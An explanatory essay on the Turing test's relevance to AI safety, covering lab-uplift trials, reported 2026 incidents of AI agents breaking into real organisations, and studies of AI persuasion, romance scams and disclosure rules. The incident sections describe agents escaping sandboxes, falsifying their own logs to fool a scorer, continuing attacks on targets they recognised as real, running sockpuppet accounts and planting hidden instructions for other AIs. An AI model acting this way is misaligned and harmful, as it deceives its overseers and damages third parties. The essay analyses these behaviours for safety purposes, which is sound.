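In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, released in February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

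This contrasts sharply with the written tests. Being able to correct a procedure on paper apparently doesn't make it easy to help a beginner carry it out, since the beginner has to notice what went wrong, describe it accurately and then make the fix.

However, the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. It shares a problem that Hayes and Ford found in the Turing test, which is that it relies on the absence of a difference to draw a conclusion. So few people finished that a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the success rate. The group with language models also did better in four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success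 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

The participants used mid-2025 models, and newer models are more capable. The trial is therefore better evidence about the gap between written tests and laboratory work than about how much today's models could help a beginner.

### Other goals than imitation

Some researchers want to keep a single, memorable test of AI but replace imitation with a more useful task. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023. A tester gives an AI system $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to study the market, think of a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. A person might still have to approve a few steps, such as opening a bank account. Suleyman wanted to measure what a system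 can do in the world, which Turing deliberately excluded by limiting his test to typed messages.

This test is closer to a measure of dangerous capability than Turing's because it requires a system to plan over months, deal with setbacks and acquire resources. OpenAI lists a model's ability to acquire resources and keep itself running among the risks it is still studying. A system that made the million could probably also run a large fraud. But the result would depend heavily on luck and the state of the market, so one success would be weaker evidence than completing a cyber range, which testers can reset and repeat under the same conditions.

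Passing Suleyman's test is also neither sufficient nor necessary for the dangerous capabilities on the companies' lists. A good salesman can pass by making a million dollars without being able to build a weapon, while a program that designs poisons would fail because it can't sell anything.

*The next Turing tests*, an article in *Science*, abandons the idea of a single contest. José Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors argue that researchers stopped using the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of general AI and superintelligence. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a University of Cambridge research centre, summarises the three standpoints they would use instead.

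Diversity is about whether a system has the right profile of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, rather than where it falls on a single scale up to human level and beyond. Partnership is about whether working with AI makes people more capable or leaves them dependent and less skilled. Systemicity is about the wider and longer-term effects on society, including on people who never use the system.

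A profile of abilities would suit the machines that matter most for safety, which are strong in some areas and weak in others. It could show that a program can design working viruses but can't hold a conversation, without averaging the two abilities into one score. The other two standpoints cover gradual harms, such as the loss of skills, that no threshold in OpenAI's or Anthropic's tables addresses. But none of the three specifies when a system becomes too dangerous to release, so developers who adopted them would still have to set thresholds and test for specific harms.

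## Incidents involving AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organisations, mostly while the agents' developers were testing them. An agent is a language model that has tools, such as a web browser, and can work on a task over many steps. A simulated network can show whether an agent is able to break in, but a real incident also shows what obstacles the agent faced and whether it got past them by convincing someone that it was a person.

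### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. The company meant the agents to work alone and offline, but some found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

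OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers already knew how to produce the hidden text without using the intended flaw, but expected an automated scorer to check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anybody.

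According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face also found that the agents had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but it found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. The known harm was the exposure of private information and the work of shutting the agents out.

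These facts are fairly secure because both Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the company responsible, investigated. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI linked the two investigations when it found credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

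The agents got in by using credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and by exploiting flaws in the company's software. Neither method required anyone to believe the agents were human. Some agents asked for access to restricted datasets, and a few received it, perhaps from people who assumed a person was asking. However, neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe this access as a step in the break-in.

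Hugging Face also rejected some agents as bots, apparently because their requests came from an OpenAI server and not because of anything they wrote. This was the closest any of the agents came to failing a Turing test, and it did not prevent the break-in, which succeeded the next day.

The agents made little effort to sound human. The first message on their main message board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which no Turing test interrogator would have mistaken for a person's writing, but other agents quickly found the board and began posting. Agents also impersonated one another, and one of them devised a way to sign messages so that the others could check who had sent them.

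The incidents involved plenty of deception, but most of it was aimed at software. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified parts of their own action logs. Wherever they found agents reasoning about this, the purpose was to trick the automated scorer, not people. One agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, which a human reviewer might have read. Because the lie was about the code, it would have worked equally well from an account that everyone knew to be a bot's. Hugging Face never adopted the change.

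### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, the earliest in April. The models were playing capture-the-flag and had been told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other.

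The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, and further infrastructure at a security company | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
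| Unreleased research model | One company's online application | Stopped, after it had already broken in |

Anthropic considered the first breach the most serious. The company described no damage beyond the unauthorised access and the information the models took. The account is almost entirely Anthropic's own, prepared with Irregular's help, and the two victims the company had reached before publishing hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR.

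None of these cases required anyone to mistake Claude for a person. Opus 4.7 and the research model attacked computers directly, using basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Mythos 5 came closer to imitation, because it had to open an email account and then an account on a public registry where programmers share software. But the sign-up pages were automated and required no conversation. The security company's automated scanner then installed the malicious software to inspect it, which gave Mythos 5 the company's credentials. The registry's security system removed the software after about an hour.

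Anthropic argues that these breaches were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had good reason to think nothing was real. This defence is reasonable for the research model, which stopped when it concluded otherwise, but weaker for Opus 4.7, whose written reasoning identified the target as a real system in all four runs.

### The Medicare portal

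The agents in the previous two cases were taking hacking tests, but an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website on 18 June had a much more ordinary task. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that it was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The website was a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked access to some of the information, and the agent got around the block.

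The agent reached non-public files, which OpenAI says contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the authorities say the agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

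OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing its agents' behaviour, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained about the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was still investigating, so the findings about harm were provisional. They are more credible because the government was openly angry with OpenAI and had little reason to play the breach down.

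To reach the files, the agent had to get past a website's access controls, but it didn't have to fool anyone. Nobody had instructed it to attack anything, so this case shows that unauthorised access can also happen outside tests that ask a model to hack.

### The agent with fake identities

An agent tried to pass for people in tests that AISI ran in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI hadn't authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

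In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used accounts in the names of several invented people to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

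AISI investigated and found no real-world harm, though it thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Its own security team discovered the incident after noticing unusual data leaving a test system. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules. AISI planned an independent review by METR. Scientific American reports that AISI declined its requests for interviews.

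Unlike the break-ins, this plan depended on imitation, because several accounts supporting the same code are persuasive only if the maintainer takes them for separate people. But its failure doesn't show that the agent failed to seem human. The maintainer may have believed that all the accounts belonged to real people and still rejected the code because it looked malicious. The maintainer would also have been easier to fool than the interrogator in a Turing test, who knows that one witness is a machine. However, a maintainer can inspect the code itself, so seeming human may not be enough to get malicious code accepted.

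AISI says that nobody told the agent to deceive people and that it did so to complete its task. This is evidence about the agent's propensity to deceive, but it is hard to interpret. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that believes it is deceiving fictional characters in an exercise may behave differently when it knows the people are real. The harm to the maintainer would have been the same either way.

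Even this agent relied on AI systems as well as people. It sent some maintainers files that they or their AI coding tools might run, and it left hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them.

### Why most of the agents had no need to imitate anyone

A computer that receives a valid password lets the user in, whether the user is a person or a program. An attacker who finds a flaw in the software may not even need the password. In both cases, access depends on whether the request meets the computer's rules, and those rules rarely concern how human the user seems. Websites that try to exclude bots are a partial exception, but Hugging Face's filter shows that such a check may test a technical detail instead of behaviour.

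An agent that uses a stolen password is impersonating the password's owner in a legal or technical sense, but this is a different skill from the one the Turing test measures. The impostor in Shieber's example of the mafia fraud gained access by passing on the right answers, and his manner made no difference. Similarly, the agents at Hugging Face needed the owners' credentials but didn't need to imitate their sense of humour or way of writing.

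The attacks required a good command of language. The OpenAI agents read a research paper about their test, divided up the work and persuaded one another to take risks. A system that can do this probably has much of what human-like conversation requires, so the two abilities may often occur together, even when an attack uses only one of them.

Imitating a human is useful when a person controls access, as the maintainer did. If companies make their software harder to break into, attackers may target employees more often, and seeming human would matter more than it did in these incidents.

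### How far the evidence goes

The cases are few, and they aren't a representative sample of harm involving AI. Most came to light because developers were checking hacking tests, which usually target software, so it isn't surprising that few involved imitation. The list is also incomplete. ITPro's article on the Medicare breach mentions six other instances of misbehaviour by agents, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Since two of the victims in Anthropic's cases and the Australian government had noticed nothing, other break-ins may have gone undiscovered. An agent that passed for a person might be especially hard to detect, which would make imitation look rarer than it is.

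Much of the evidence also comes from the companies whose models were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report. The investigators took no payment and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material because there was so much of it, and they couldn't rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for broader inquiries, which would also examine whether an agent had taken active steps to deceive people.

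All of these incidents arose in tests, and in the three sets of hacking tests the models ran without some of the safeguards used in the public versions. Anthropic says its safeguards would have blocked its models' behaviour, and OpenAI says its safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, the incidents are better evidence of what the models can do than of what ordinary users should expect from them. The harm was also far below what OpenAI defines as severe.

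Nobody has reported giving the agents in these incidents a Turing test, but they could probably pass one, as could Astra and Mythos Preview. The incidents therefore can't refute the claim that passing is necessary for dangerous capability. But they weaken the main reason for believing it, which is that a machine would have to fool people before it could harm them.

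## When passing as human is itself the danger

The agents that broke into computers in 2026 mostly had to get past software, so passing as human made little difference. But in a fraud or a fake friendship, the victim cooperates only because they believe they are dealing with a person. In those cases, the Turing test measures part of the dangerous capability itself, which is the best argument for its relevance to AI safety.

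In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the preprint of their San Diego experiments, Jones and Bergen (2025) leave open whether the test measures intelligence. They argue that it does measure substitutability, or whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Such a system could take over work that consists of short conversations, or replace a stranger, a friend or a romantic partner online. They also consider the test an exacting measure of deception, since a machine wins by convincing the interrogator that it is human. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models, and Bergen says many people would like to use bots to get others to share their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product.

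OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk thresholds don't cover the ability to pass as human, although a scammer might find GPT-4.5 more useful than a model that is much better at hacking.

### Counterfeit people

Daniel Dennett once defied anyone to improve on Turing's test, but he came to see machines that pass for people, which he called counterfeit people, as a threat to civilisation. His 2023 *Atlantic* essay, *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, starts from the premise that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Counterfeit people would let the most powerful individuals, companies and governments control everyone else's attention by distracting and confusing them and exploiting their fears. Citizens manipulated in this way can't give informed consent, and Dennett expected them to accept their own subjugation.

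In a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, Dennett calls counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted the law to forbid making them or passing them along, much as it does with forged money. Jones and Bergen take up the comparison, suggesting that imitation company could reduce the value people place on real company, as forged notes debase a currency. A large number of machines that pass as human could cause this harm even if no criminal were involved and none of the machines were unusually clever.

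The comparison with counterfeit money fits some of Dennett's fears better than others. A forged banknote does damage only while people believe it is genuine, but a machine might distract people or exploit their fears just as well if every message were labeled "AI". If so, passing as human isn't what makes the machine dangerous, and a ban on counterfeit people wouldn't stop it.

### A week of false friendship

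Romance scams depend on a false identity. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies one kind, romance-baiting, in which scammers spend weeks or months building an online friendship or romance and then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, using the forced labour of trafficked people.

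The researchers interviewed 145 scam insiders. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, mostly by text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on said workers used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish or draft their messages. Nobody described a scam that a model ran from beginning to end. Trafficked workers still cost less than the models, and senior specialists took over when it was time to take the money.

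Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment on WhatsApp to test whether a model could gain people's trust by itself. Volunteers from a university community agreed to chat with two partners every day for a week, believing the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person with six hours' training, and the other was a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment.

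Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% installed the machine's app and 18% installed the person's. They also reported more trust in the machine (p = 0.007). Some briefly suspected that it was a machine, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. When it forgot a volunteer's name, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion.

The percentages amount to about ten people against four, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle, and some people may have preferred the tool. Real scammers have far more practice than the human partners had, and agreeing to install a free app is much easier than handing over one's savings.

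After the experiment, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been a machine, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. In a three-party Turing test, that would have been a bad failure for the machine, with a win rate of 9%. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, since people who know there was a machine reinterpret oddities they had explained away. But hindsight alone can't make people right, so the volunteers must have had real clues, which they hadn't acted on because nobody had warned them to look. Turing's interrogator has that warning from the start, unlike the victim of a scam. This wasn't a proper Turing test, because the volunteers couldn't ask further questions, but it suggests that a machine could fail one and still deceive unsuspecting people for a week.

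Passing a short test isn't sufficient for this kind of fraud either. A romance scammer has to remember what the victim said last week, start conversations as well as answer them, and keep a life story consistent for months. A language model doesn't do all this unaided, and Gressel and colleagues had to build a larger system around theirs to last seven days. A syndicate also needs a fake investment site, a way to launder the money, and face-swapping software for occasional video calls. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer tests would better predict how well models could sustain such a deception. Even in a long test, though, the interrogator would lose nothing by being wrong, while the scam succeeds only if the victim makes a very costly decision.

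### Invented witnesses on Reddit

A covert political campaign has to convince many people that its messages come from ordinary citizens. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested this by running AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. They did not tell the forum's users. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some comments drew on personal details that another model had inferred from the earlier posts of the user being answered.

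None of the users had consented, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The moderators learnt of the experiment only afterwards and made it public in April 2025. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content and that the study would have been impossible if people had known about it. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

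A draft of the results reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by people, and that no user had voiced suspicion that an AI wrote them. The first figure deserves little weight because the paper never went through peer review and compared the AI with whoever happened to comment, rather than with people trying equally hard to persuade. The researchers also ran no accounts that were openly AI, so they couldn't measure how much the disguise helped.

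Passing as human must have mattered for some of the comments, because an account of surviving rape carries weight as testimony only if readers believe it happened to someone. A disguise can also make one operator look like many people, as the agent with fake identities tried to do.

### Gates that admit only people

Many websites try to block automated accounts with a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The interrogator is a computer, and the visitor must do something easy for people but hard for programs, such as picking out the pictures that contain traffic lights.

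Some of these tasks are no longer hard for programs. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and two colleagues at ETH Zurich adapted an image-recognition program to solve picture challenges from Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v2, and it solved every one they gave it. General models did worse when the company Roundtable tested them on the same system in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. Newer models may well do better.

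The image-recognition program can't type a sentence, so it would fail a conversational Turing test. GPT-5 passed a 15-minute one in the third San Diego study, but the program is much better at getting through a gate meant for people. Passing the conversational test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting through this gate.

Conversation can still help a machine that gets stuck. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The model came up with this lie itself, though the researchers had given it a good deal of other help.

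### Persuasion without a disguise

An argument doesn't depend on who makes it the way testimony does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

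The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win a prize of £1,000. Another group consisted of 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
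|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

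Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or ask them to guess, so these results alone can't show that the AI would have done as well if participants had known what it was. One comparison suggests that its advantage didn't come from seeming human. The AI normally answered at once with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's speed and length, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, probably because it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had returned for eight hours of coaching.

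These effects fall far short of controlling what people think. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers, and a campaign would find it much harder to keep strangers talking for 14 minutes. But false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, and participants were poor at spotting the false ones.

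*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly what happens when people recognise the machine. In its experiment, 900 people debated a social or political question for ten minutes with GPT-4 or another participant, then said what they thought their opponent was. They recognised GPT-4 in about three-quarters of its debates. They called human opponents human 52% of the time, roughly twice as often as they called GPT-4 human, so GPT-4 would have failed a two-party Turing test.

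GPT-4 still argued at least as persuasively as people did. When it had basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without those facts, its lead wasn't statistically significant. The original paper also claimed that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the facts than without them. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error and withdrew that claim, because the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

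Participants who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who believed they were facing a person. This is only a correlation, and good arguments may have led people to guess that an AI had written them. But if GPT-4 had needed to pass as human to persuade people, we would expect the opposite.

### What a label changes

Researchers can isolate the effect of passing as human by showing people the same message under different labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

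The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. They raised it about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more). Almost 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't simply ignored it. Few people have firm opinions on the topics tested, so the result may not extend to more divisive subjects.

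Other evidence is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. However, Gallegos and colleagues note that people's ratings of a message don't reliably predict whether it changes their minds. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought it was a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite people's perception of them as AI, which suggests that this perception makes them less persuasive but doesn't prevent them from changing minds.

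Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. All of them talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers varied what they disclosed about it:

| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
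| A prominent AI label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made almost no difference, probably because people didn't need it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The experiment therefore can't show how a label would affect someone who believed the chatbot was a person. It does show that a chatbot can change people's opinions even when almost all of them know it is an AI.

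Participants resisted more when they learnt what the chatbot was trying to do. The instructions they saw included an order to conceal its persuasive purpose, which may have made them especially wary. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly found that people warned about a model's bias were less likely to call it persuasive.

These results show that only some of the harms Dennett feared depend on people mistaking a machine for a human. A fake romance, an invented witness or a crowd of imaginary supporters loses most of its effect once people know a machine is behind it. Arguments remain largely persuasive even when people know a machine wrote them, so a system can persuade people this way without passing a Turing test.

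### What disclosure rules can prevent

Dennett's proposal to outlaw counterfeit people has a milder counterpart in European law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, so it roughly covers the cases where a system might otherwise pass for human.

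This rule should work best against businesses that have something to lose. If a company that sells a companionship app or automates its sales calls lets customers believe they are talking to a person, it breaks the law, and an injured customer or a regulator can cite the rule against it.

A criminal syndicate that relies on forced labour is unlikely to label its AI-written messages. Many of these messages might not count as a conversation with an AI anyway, because a worker pastes ChatGPT's drafts into the chat and the victim is dealing with a person.

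Victims also can't rely on asking whether they are talking to an AI. Gressel and colleagues set up models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human character, then put five simple questions or challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", to each model 20 times. None admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 trials. Developers could train their models to answer truthfully even when playing a human character. That would make commercial models less useful to scammers, but scammers could still retrain a freely available model and run it on their own computers.

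Content filters are no substitute, at least for this kind of scam. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money, so the messages looked like ordinary affection. The filters flagged some of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment.

Disclosing that a system is an AI also does little to weaken its arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore suggest that operators should also have to disclose the chatbot's purpose and instructions. They base this on a separate EU regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors. Such a rule would depend on operators describing their purposes honestly, so the researchers want it to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that people may get used to the notices and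 pay less attention to them. Even in their experiment, where the notice was new and accurate, it only halved the chatbot's effect.
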